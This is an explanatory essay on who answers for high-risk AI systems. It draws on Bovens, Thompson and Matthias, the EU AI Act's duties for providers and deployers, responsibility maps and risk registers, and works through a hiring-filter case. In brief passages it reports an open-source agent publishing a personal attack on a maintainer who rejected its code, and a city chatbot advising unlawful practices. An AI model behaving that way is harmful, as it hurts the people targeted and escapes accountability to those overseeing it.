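# Accountability for AI Systems in High-Risk Uses: Who Answers for Design, Development and Deployment

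## What it means to hold someone accountable for an AI system

Accountability for an AI system means that identifiable people or organisations must answer for what the system does. They must explain how it reached a result, and whoever hears the explanation must be able to question it and impose consequences if it is inadequate. Scholars of public administration worked out most of these ideas before the current wave of AI, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have since adapted them. The ideas matter most where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a diagnosis, or whom the police investigate. Few organisations build and run such a system alone. Often one company trains the underlying model, another turns it into a product and a third uses the product on members of the public, so each can blame the others when someone is harmed.

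### An actor and a forum

Much writing about AI now relies on the definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes a relationship between two parties. An actor, which can be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the person or body to whom it owes the account. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. Politicians use the term more broadly, for almost anything good about an institution, and Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

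Bovens insists that an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, even if none follow. Otherwise, he argues, the actor merely provides information and commits itself to nothing. Besides fines, consequences can include bad publicity that ends a career, or redress obtained by an ombudsman with no power to punish. They may also come from a body other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste that only a parliament can act on.

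Transparency and consultation alone do not meet this definition of accountability. A software vendor that publishes its documentation is transparent, but it is not accountable until a particular forum can question it about what it published. An employer that consults a trade union before buying software has let the union influence the decision, but has not yet answered for it. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but it also affects conduct beforehand, because an actor that expects awkward questions tends to adjust what it does in advance.

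Most actors face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An account that satisfies one forum may be useless to another. When an employer uses screening software to reject an applicant, a court may ask whether the rejection was lawful, the board whether the software saved money, and the applicant why she did not get an interview.

### High-risk uses, and a hiring case

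A use of AI is high-risk when it can seriously affect someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Sorting patients in an emergency room and steering a car are both high-risk uses. The use matters more than the technology, since the same model might draft a job advertisement, with little at stake, and then rank the applicants, which is high-risk. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, identifies high-risk uses from a list of categories that includes recruitment.

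A hypothetical hiring case illustrates the difficulties. A company, here called the model company, trains a general-purpose model that other firms can adapt to their own tasks, such as a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots. A vendor uses that model to build a hiring filter that scores job applications. The vendor fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case records of past hires. An employer buys the filter and sets the pass mark, the score below which an application goes no further. The employer's recruiter reviews the results before the letters go out. One applicant who could have done the job well scores below the mark. The recruiter lets the result stand, and the employer rejects her.

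The model company, which trains the model, and the vendor, which adapts it, are both developers. The employer is a deployer because it uses the system in its own work. EU law adds the role of provider, for whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, and gives each role different duties. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes much the same chain in real recruitment, from the company behind a general-purpose model to a software provider, then a human resources department, and finally the applicants.

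### Accountability, responsibility, causation and liability

The word "responsible" has several meanings. In the weakest sense, people are responsible for whatever they help cause. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers start talking and eventually marry. The passenger helped cause the marriage, but nobody is entitled to demand that the passenger account for it.

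The usual test for a cause relies on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. If a rejected job applicant would have reached an interview had an employer set a lower pass mark, the pass mark is a cause of her rejection. By this test, an outcome can have many causes. The applicant might also have reached an interview if the system had been trained on different records, the recruiter had been more attentive or her CV had been worded differently. The test connects an act with an outcome, but it does not establish how much the act mattered or whether anyone did wrong.

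Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure something is done, such as the recruiter's duty to catch mistakes. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for a past outcome, and it usually depends on what a person knew and could have done. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone or face a penalty, and some laws impose it on parties who did nothing wrong.

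Each of these can fall on a different party. Suppose the past hiring records led the filter to mark down anyone with a break in employment, and the vendor noticed this in testing but told no one. The model company is a cause of the rejection, since the filter would not exist without its model, but the company has done nothing blameworthy. The recruiter had the forward-looking responsibility to catch wrong rejections. The vendor carries most of the backward-looking responsibility, because it knew about the problem. A court might well hold the employer liable, as the party that turned the applicant down. The vendor, though most at fault, is accountable to nobody if neither the applicant nor any regulator or court can question it.

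### Many hands

The difficulty of deciding who is responsible when many people are involved is much older than AI. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold the organisation itself to account, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, or judge each individual by what he or she contributed. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, though it requires the most investigation.

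He had single organisations in mind. Nobody heads the model company, the vendor and the employer together, so a forum that holds organisations accountable must still divide responsibility for the outcome among the three. Each can also use the excuse that it controls only part of the system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how firms in such chains take responsibility only for the components they control and may overlook harm elsewhere. A machine-learning engineer whom Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) quote in *No One to Blame* said, "I am just using someone else's component."

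Returning to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson took apart another familiar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it clears one person it clears the next, and in the end nobody is responsible. The simple counterfactual test invites this result. Say the employer had run two filters, each of which would have rejected the applicant without the other. Take either away and she still fails, so by the simple test neither filter caused the rejection. Thompson therefore adopts an amended test, under which an act counts as a cause if the outcome would have needed it had no other sufficient cause been present. Both filters now count. (Mathematical models of causation can go further and assign degrees.)

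Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more exactly. Perhaps no particular person caused "an unfair hiring system", but it may be possible to identify who released the filter without checking the hiring records.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Even a forum that knows every participant may find that none of them chose the behaviour at issue. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we may justly hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act otherwise. This principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. Manufacturers transfer control to users through written or tacit instructions.

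Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The operator did nothing unusual. The manufacturer can reply that nobody could have predicted this wait, because the system had altered its own parameters since installation. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. He thought society could not close it by giving up such machines, which was unrealistic, or by stretching the traditional rules, which would be unjust to the people blamed.

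MyCity, a chatbot that New York City set up to advise people on starting and running a business, shows the same pattern. It told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*), although nobody at City Hall had written code for those answers.

This argument seems to excuse the vendor of the hiring filter less than it excuses the lift manufacturer. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. The filter stays fixed once sold, and the vendor can run thousands of trial applications through it before release. Matthias anticipated a similar objection and replied that a statistic about average performance is no guarantee against the individual error. But negligence does not require foreseeing the individual error. On Thompson's account,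 an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable. A vendor whose own tests show the filter rejecting good applicants knows that such mistakes are probable, even if nobody could predict which applicants it would reject. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might answer for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings.

### Evidence in someone else's hands

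In an AI supply chain, the party that must account for a decision often lacks the facts to do so. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that, under the AI Act, an employer must be able to give a rejected applicant a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision. But the vendor holds the fine-tuning records, and the model company knows how it trained the underlying model.

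*AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a developer in this position, who must explain every prediction but cannot probe a supplier's model as freely as one built in-house. The developer has to build an explanation from the suppliers' explanations, and the result can become less reliable as it passes along the chain. Applicants are worse off than the developer. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), they can complain and contest decisions but cannot see the scoring. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how their tools perform for different customers.

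*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says suppliers probably keep knowledge of risks to themselves because of commercial confidentiality, and adds that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) argued in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* that developers should tell deployers which uses they intended, and that deployers should tell developers what they changed and what happened in practice.

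### Whether the gap can close

Writers on the responsibility gap range from "fatalists", who think nothing can close it, to "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to cope. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses these labels and puts Matthias among the fatalists. The philosopher Deborah Johnson gave the most direct reply to him in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), where she argues that whether a gap opens depends on human choices and not on how complex the technology is. She separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one. A society can decide to use machines that no one fully understands or controls without also deciding that no one will answer for them. Strict liability, which requires a party to pay for harm even if it was not at fault, already holds people responsible for things they could not control. Engineers also have a professional duty to account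 to the public for dangerous products.

Organisations can make similar choices internally. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) says a decision procedure has a responsibility gap if something can go wrong without any participant being counterfactually responsible, which roughly means that none of them could have prevented it. Some procedures have no such gaps, and designers can aim for those. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that specific people are responsible if this isn't done. He wants overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that these goals conflict, since the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation.

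Medicine often seems to lack this kind of assignment. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, meaning that hospitals and suppliers have not clearly divided the duties or do not carry them out. Agyei specifies that the term does not mean an absence of law.

Johnson's reply is convincing about accountability and liability but weaker about blame. Strict liability determines who pays, but it does not make it fair to condemn the payer, and Matthias was worried about unfair condemnation. Thompson likewise grants that the damage an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. Some gap in blame may be permanent, but it is arguably the least important gap for an applicant who wants an explanation and another chance at the job.

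Nguyen and colleagues pose a harder challenge. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable. They list 20 warning signs of such arrangements and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run for themselves. One OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of a programming library who had rejected its code, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. A single researcher coded all the interviews, so the 20 signs work better as a checklist than as a measurement. The argument is closer to Johnson's than it first appears, because Nguyen and colleagues locate the fault in the arrangement and allow that a different one could make accountability possible.

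The hiring case needs a smaller change than OpenClaw. The applicant can find out who the employer is, the employer knows its vendor, and the vendor knows whose model it licensed. Laws and contracts can require the employer, the vendor and the model's provider each to keep particular evidence and explain particular decisions.

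## Assigning duties to developers, providers and deployers

Organisations that build or use a high-risk system can decide before release who will answer for each part of its behaviour. They can record this in a responsibility map, a table with one row for every decision that can change what the system does. Legislation sets some of the entries. In the EU, the AI Act gives many duties to the provider and fewer to the deployer, and a deployer can become a provider unintentionally.

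### Drawing up a responsibility map

The first step is to list the decisions. A checklist helps because choices about settings are easier to overlook than choices about training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, sorts changes to a high-risk system into four layers: the model itself (such as fine-tuning on different data), the surrounding system (such as a new data source), the safeguards, and the organisation (such as moving monitoring from one company to another). CERRE suggested the list to regulators who are writing guidance, but it works just as well for reviewing a product with its engineers.

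The map then records who can make each decision and who can see its effects, since these are often different people. It also lists the one party who answers for the decision, that party's deputy, and a rule for handing over responsibility when the job or the supplier changes. The answerable party must have the power to change the decision. If a junior recruiter were named as answerable for a pass mark she cannot change, she would only be a scapegoat.

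Organisations can fail to assign responsibility clearly even when the law requires them to assess their risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments under the country's online safety law and found that many online services had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

For the hiring case, the map might look like this:

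| Decision | Who can make it | Who can see its effects | Who answers | Deputy | Handover rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter or retire the underlying model | Model company | Vendor, if it retests the filter | Model company's release manager | Its head of testing | Vendor gets a new contact before the next release |
| Move the filter to a newer model | Vendor | Vendor in its tests; employer in shifting scores | Vendor's product manager | Its lead engineer | Successor reruns the tests before any further change |
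| Choose the hiring records for fine-tuning | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor's data manager | Its product manager | Successor signs for the list of known faults |
| Set the pass mark | Employer | Employer, but only for applicants who pass | Head of recruitment | HR operations manager | Successor confirms or changes the mark within a month |
| Use the filter for other jobs or for promotions | Employer | Employer; vendor only if the employer reports it | HR director | Head of recruitment | No new uses until a successor is in post |
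| Let a score stand or overrule it | Recruiter | Recruiter for one applicant; head of recruitment for the pattern | Recruiter | A second recruiter | Open cases pass on with written reasons |
| Stop using the filter | Employer | Employer | HR director | Head of recruitment | Deputy holds the power at once |

The pass mark row is difficult because the employer sees only the applicants who get through. It learns nothing about good applicants below the mark unless someone reads a sample of the rejected applications. In the fine-tuning row, the vendor's tests may show that the filter marks down career breaks. Nobody else can notice this, so the data manager needs a duty to tell the employer. The map therefore also shows what information each company must get from the others.

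### The AI Act's division of duties

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, so in the hiring case the vendor has a provider's duties and the employer has a deployer's. The model company, as the provider of a general-purpose model, has separate duties to document how it trained and tested the model and to give information to the companies that build on it.

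The EU AI Act gives most of the duties to the provider. *Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to make sure that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must have a quality management system and keep the documentation and any logs it controls. Before release, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, which is a check against those requirements. It must then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking, register the system and provide a contact address. It must also correct any faults found and prove compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request.

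The employer's list, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, mostly concerns daily use. The employer must:

- follow the vendor's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
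- suspend the system and tell the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the vendor first;
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and tell staff and their representatives before using one on the workforce.

Few of these duties require a particular result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a deployer guarantees that monitoring exists, but not that it will prevent harm. The duty to suspend is an exception because it is absolute once the employer has reason to suspect a risk. The same paper warns that such detailed process rules invite box-ticking. An authority can easily verify that the vendor ran tests, but it is much harder to verify whether the tests improved the filter.

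For nearly all of this, the forum, in Bovens's terms, is a public authority. These two articles give the applicant little more than notice that the system is in use. Her right to an explanation comes from elsewhere in the Act.

Some deployers do not realise that they have duties of their own. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner describes a recurring belief among deployers that compliance is "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience with clients, so it does not show how common the belief is.

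### Three ways to become the provider

An employer's status as a deployer can change. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the provider's duties if it does any of three things.

One way a deployer can become a provider is by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If the employer were a retail chain that relabelled the filter and supplied it to its franchisees as its own product, it would become the provider. The rule allows a contract to allocate the duties differently.

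Another is to make a substantial modification to a high-risk system. This means a change after release that was not planned for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A planned change therefore does not count, even if it alters the results.

In a CERRE example very close to the hiring case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, since the purpose, the data and the functions all changed.

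It is much less clear about smaller changes. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, or retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups. It might also adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off through the vendor's settings screen, without changing the code or the training data. Any of these changes could affect who gets rejected.

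In the hiring case, whether the employer becomes a provider depends largely on what the vendor assessed. Suppose the vendor tested pass marks from 50 to 80. An employer that lowers the mark from 70 to 60 remains a deployer, because the vendor planned for that change. If the vendor assessed the filter only at 70, the same change could make the employer a provider, but only if it also affects compliance. The vendor therefore has some control over who later has the provider's duties, which CERRE describes as a strategic choice. Before buying, an employer should ask which settings and jobs the assessment covered.

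Whoever makes a substantial modification to the system, whether the vendor or the employer, must carry out a new conformity assessment. The EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE uses to interpret the Act, does not require new tests of anything the change did not affect.

The remaining way to become a provider is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The employer might drop the vendor's filter, license a general chatbot, and build a tool on it that ranks CVs. It would then be the provider of a high-risk system even though it had not altered the chatbot. CERRE sees a harder case in an employer that gives the chatbot to all its staff as an office assistant. Recruiters start using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates side by side. Nobody has decided to deploy a hiring system, and it is unclear at what point the employer has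 one.

### What the first provider still owes

Once another party becomes the provider of a particular system, the original provider no longer has that role for that system but must still cooperate. Under the amended Article 25, this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. In June 2026, before the final text appeared, CERRE complained that it was unclear which documents and what kind of access the original provider owed. The amended article addresses part of that complaint.

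However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes little sense for the vendor, whose filter was high-risk from the start, but it suits the chatbot company. A sentence in the company's terms of use could leave the employer with a provider's full duties and no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. That seems fair if the employer ignored a plain warning, but it is less fair to the applicant, who never saw the terms.

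CERRE finds several other matters unsettled:

- The Act does not appear to require a party that modifies a system to tell the original provider.
- A supplier that used the opt-out may still have to help when another company builds its system into a high-risk product, because the separate rule on component suppliers has no opt-out.
- An AI agent might start doing high-risk work as part of some larger task, without anyone having chosen that use.
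- Many small updates could add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that the authorities consider a periodic check for this.

CERRE also describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, in which a surgical risk score feeds the systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor for deterioration after the operation. The risk score's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The later systems now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them on, and the ward alarm may perform worse although nobody has changed it. No single system has undergone a substantial modification. A responsibility map can handle this better than the legal test if the hospital adds a row for changes to each score that another system depends on and names someone to answer for the combined systems.

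CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules as far as possible, so that fear of more paperwork doesn't stop companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are CERRE members and supported or contributed to the project, would benefit from this approach. But CERRE's worked examples are useful whatever the authorities decide.

### Modifying a general-purpose model

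Because the vendor also fine-tuned the model company's model, it might count as the provider of a new general-purpose model as well as of a hiring system. The Act gives no test for this, so the Commission supplied one in guidelines, which the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴.

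Fine-tuning on records of past hires would normally use a tiny fraction of the computing power set as the threshold, so the vendor is very unlikely to become the provider of the model. It remains the provider of the filter, because that role depends on the filter's purpose, not computing power. When a modifier does meet the threshold, its duties cover only the modification.

Computing power is a poor guide to harm in a case like this one. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of biased hiring records takes almost no computing power but can change who gets an interview. Orrick points out that fine-tuning can give a model different biases, yet below the threshold neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the model's documentation. Orrick reads them as leaving the job with the original provider, which did not make the change and has no legal right to be told about it. The guidelines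 also don't specify whether several smaller modifications count together, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet bind the vendor or the employer. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. The rules for general-purpose models, which contain the model company's main duties under the Act, already apply, as the law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

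Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the postponement because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) is dated 16 June 2026, when Parliament adopted its position. The Council gave its approval on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, the date in its title, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and the regulation entered into force three days later.

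According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is partly due to missing standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, each provider must work out for itself what is enough to comply. Member states were also late in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only when standards and guidance were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

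The first standard, EN 18286, arrived in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October, after a Commission decision in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, which is only one of the provider's duties. It sets out how a vendor should organise its work, but not how accurate or fair a hiring filter has to be.

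The legal scholar Raposo (2026) doubts that the extra time will help. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU merely bought itself time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the amendments do leave its core requirements in place. But "cosmetic" slightly understates the changes. They include a new list of what an original provider owes, and they let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help an employer find out whether its own pass mark is causing bias.

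### What contracts can shift

Article 25 of the Act requires the vendor and the model company to set out in a written contract the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. Those who publish free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees parts of the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

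Contracts can also shift costs. Orrick advises model companies to require customers to report any fine-tuning, submit to audits, pay for updated documentation and reimburse fines caused by the customer's breach. An employer can likewise bargain for protections such as notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, the vendor's test results, and compensation if the vendor conceals a known fault.

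The duties themselves are harder to transfer. The rule on rebranding expressly allows the parties to allocate obligations by contract, but Article 26 has no such provision. The employer can pay the vendor to store its logs or train its recruiters. If the vendor fails, the employer may get its money back, but the authority will still question the employer.

Even a generous contract may not give the buyer the facts it needs. Suppliers may withhold what they consider confidential and, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out, a buyer has to know what to ask for. An employer that has never thought about career breaks won't ask how the filter treats them. This is a good reason to draw up the map before negotiating, since the column on who can see each effect shows what to request.

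### Upstream or with the deployer

Whether the law should place more of the burden on the companies that build models and systems is partly a question of values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts considered this question. In a Delphi study, participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. They rated the responsibility of seven types of actor for 24 kinds of AI risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise.

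Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies scores in the same range for most risks. They rated deployers moderately to highly responsible for many risks. They gave the people affected scores of only 2 to 3, although they considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

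These scores show what a large group of specialists expects of developers, but not whether duties on developers would work better, because the study did not cover which measures are effective. The definition of responsibility also combined whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills, and how far it causes the harm, so we can't tell which of these a respondent had in mind when giving a score of 5. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle them. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

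The case for upstream duties is strongest where one model can cause the same harm wherever it is used. Saeri and colleagues argue that for dangers such as AI-enabled weapons, deployers would act too late or on too small a scale. A fault in the model company's model could also spread to every hiring product built on it, and fixing it once is better than asking a thousand employers to find it. The case is weaker for a pass mark, because the model company does not know it exists and the employer can change it in a minute.

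Placing the duty on deployers also stops them from using the model as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which recounts the case, nevertheless objects to regulating deployers alone, because they then answer for risks they can neither understand nor control. It adds that deployers may prefer not to know about problems, because careful monitoring produces evidence against them.

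It keeps the deployer primarily responsible and divides the remaining responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This seems about right for hiring, where it makes the employer responsible for the pass mark, the vendor for the training records, and the model company for faults that no customer could detect. It would be a weaker answer for a harm that the deployer had no realistic way to foresee or stop.

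UK financial regulation takes a different approach from the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets outcomes that banks and insurers must achieve for their customers, whatever technology they use. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes designated staff personally responsible. Firms must report breaches of the conduct rules, and individuals can face penalties. If a lender used a faulty credit-scoring model, named managers would therefore have to answer for it. The AI Act does not require this of the employer in the hiring case.

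The UK scheme is less strict in practice than it sounds. Regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed their guidance, which, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reduces the standard to something like due diligence. The FCA also has not settled whether a manager can blame an AI system that acted on its own. Its 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance left that to a future reform of liability law. The scheme concentrates on the firm that deals with the customer and has only begun to reach technology suppliers, through a separate regime for those critical to the financial system. The AI Act covers the vendor far better, but it lets the employer answer as a company and does not specify which manager has to explain the pass mark.

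## Assessing risks and naming who accepts them

A responsibility map shows who answers for each decision about a system, but not how much harm that person may tolerate. Organisations can set this out in a risk register, a list of the ways a system could do harm. Each entry gives one risk an owner, a measure and a limit. Someone with authority then signs a decision to accept the risk, reduce it or refuse it. Refusing a risk means not using the system, or at least not for that purpose.

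The signed decision gives a forum, in Bovens's sense, a person to question. A court investigating a wrongful rejection can ask the manager who signed it why she considered 500 mistakes a year acceptable and what she did when the number rose. If nobody had signed, the court may learn only that the employer knew, as every employer does, that hiring filters make mistakes.

### The risk management cycle

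Most schemes for managing AI risk follow a similar cycle, which the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023) divides into four steps. An organisation defines the system's scope, its context and the criteria for judging it. It then assesses how likely and how serious each harm is. It treats the risks by stopping, preventing or reducing the harm, in proportion to its size. It also governs the process throughout, which includes monitoring, keeping records and consulting people. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, warns that small risks can add up. A hiring filter that marks down career breaks may deny an applicant one interview at one employer, but if fifty employers use it, she may struggle to find work.

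Two documents turn this cycle into detailed requirements: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standard, published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work.

| OECD step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
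|---|---|---|
| Define | Document the purpose, the people affected and the organisation's risk tolerance | Set the scope of the management system and the criteria for acceptable risk |
| Assess | Estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, test in conditions like those of real use, and record what nobody can measure | Assess the risks, and separately assess the impact on individuals, groups and society |
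| Treat | Decide whether to go ahead; mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each major risk; record what remains | Choose controls, justify leaving any out, and have designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk |
| Govern | Executives take responsibility for risk decisions; staff know their roles | Top management sets the policy and reviews the results |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Internal auditors, and an outside certification body if the organisation wants a certificate |

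NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) usefully asks organisations to assign responsibility for switching off a system that does not work as intended, and to involve assessors who did not build it. Its guidance on disclosing the remaining risks is weaker. It asks organisations to document them for the companies that acquire the system and for its end users, which leaves out affected people such as job applicants, although it elsewhere asks for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal. Transferring a risk has a similar weakness, because insurance can cover an employer's losses from a wrongful rejection but does not get the applicant an interview.

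NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and under revision. It now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision will presumably drop the framework's category on workforce diversity. The notice does not mention the framework's separate item on evaluating fairness and bias.

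Outside auditors can certify a vendor to ISO/IEC 42001, but buyers can misread the certificate. Like EN 18286, the standard covers how a vendor organises its work, so a certificate does not show that the hiring filter is accurate.

A regulator can add the outside check that a voluntary framework lacks. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including in lending decisions. Its topics include governance, vendor risk and independent challenge inside the bank. The document uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

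### An entry for the hiring filter

Suppose the employer in the hiring case receives 12,000 applications a year and the filter passes 30 per cent of them. The other 8,400 applicants score below the pass mark. Before launch, two recruiters read a random sample of applications from below the mark without seeing the scores, and would have interviewed 4 per cent of them. If the sample was representative, the filter will wrongly reject about 336 people a year. The register entry might look like this:

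| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The filter rejects applicants whom the employer's own recruiters would have interviewed |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the applicants; the employer also loses good candidates |
| Owner | Head of recruitment, who sets the pass mark |
| Measure | Each quarter, two recruiters read 400 of the roughly 2,100 rejected applications, chosen at random, without seeing the scores |
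| Expected level | 4 per cent of rejections, or 336 people a year |
| Limit | 6 per cent, or 504 people a year |
| Trigger for a pause | 24 or more wrongful rejections among the 400 |
| Who may order a pause | HR director, or the head of recruitment in the director's absence |
| During a pause | Recruiters read every new application and reread that quarter's rejections |
| Decision | HR director accepts the risk up to the limit for twelve months, with written reasons, signature and date |

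The owner and the signatory are different people, so the manager who set the pass mark does not also decide whether its errors are acceptable. The entry gives the limit both as 6 per cent and as 504 rejected applicants, because a percentage alone is easier to sign for.

The size of the sample matters as much as the limit. With a sample of 400, the employer will pause needlessly in only about one quarter in fifty if the true rate stays at 4 per cent, and will detect a doubling to 8 per cent about 96 per cent of the time. If the employer instead read only 50 applications and paused at three wrongful rejections, the limit would still be 6 per cent. But it would miss a doubling nearly a quarter of the time and pause needlessly about a third of the time, so managers would soon learn to ignore the trigger.

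At ten minutes per application, the two recruiters spend about 530 hours a year reading the larger sample, while the filter saves about 1,400 hours by sparing staff a full reading of the rejected applications. An employer may decide that the larger sample takes too much time, but it then has to accept in writing that it will know less about its mistakes.

The 6 per cent is a judgement that depends partly on the alternative, which is why NIST asks organisations to consider approaches that do not use AI. The filter is an improvement if recruiters working alone wrongly reject 8 per cent, but if they wrongly reject only 2 per cent, the HR director needs a better reason to use it than saving time.

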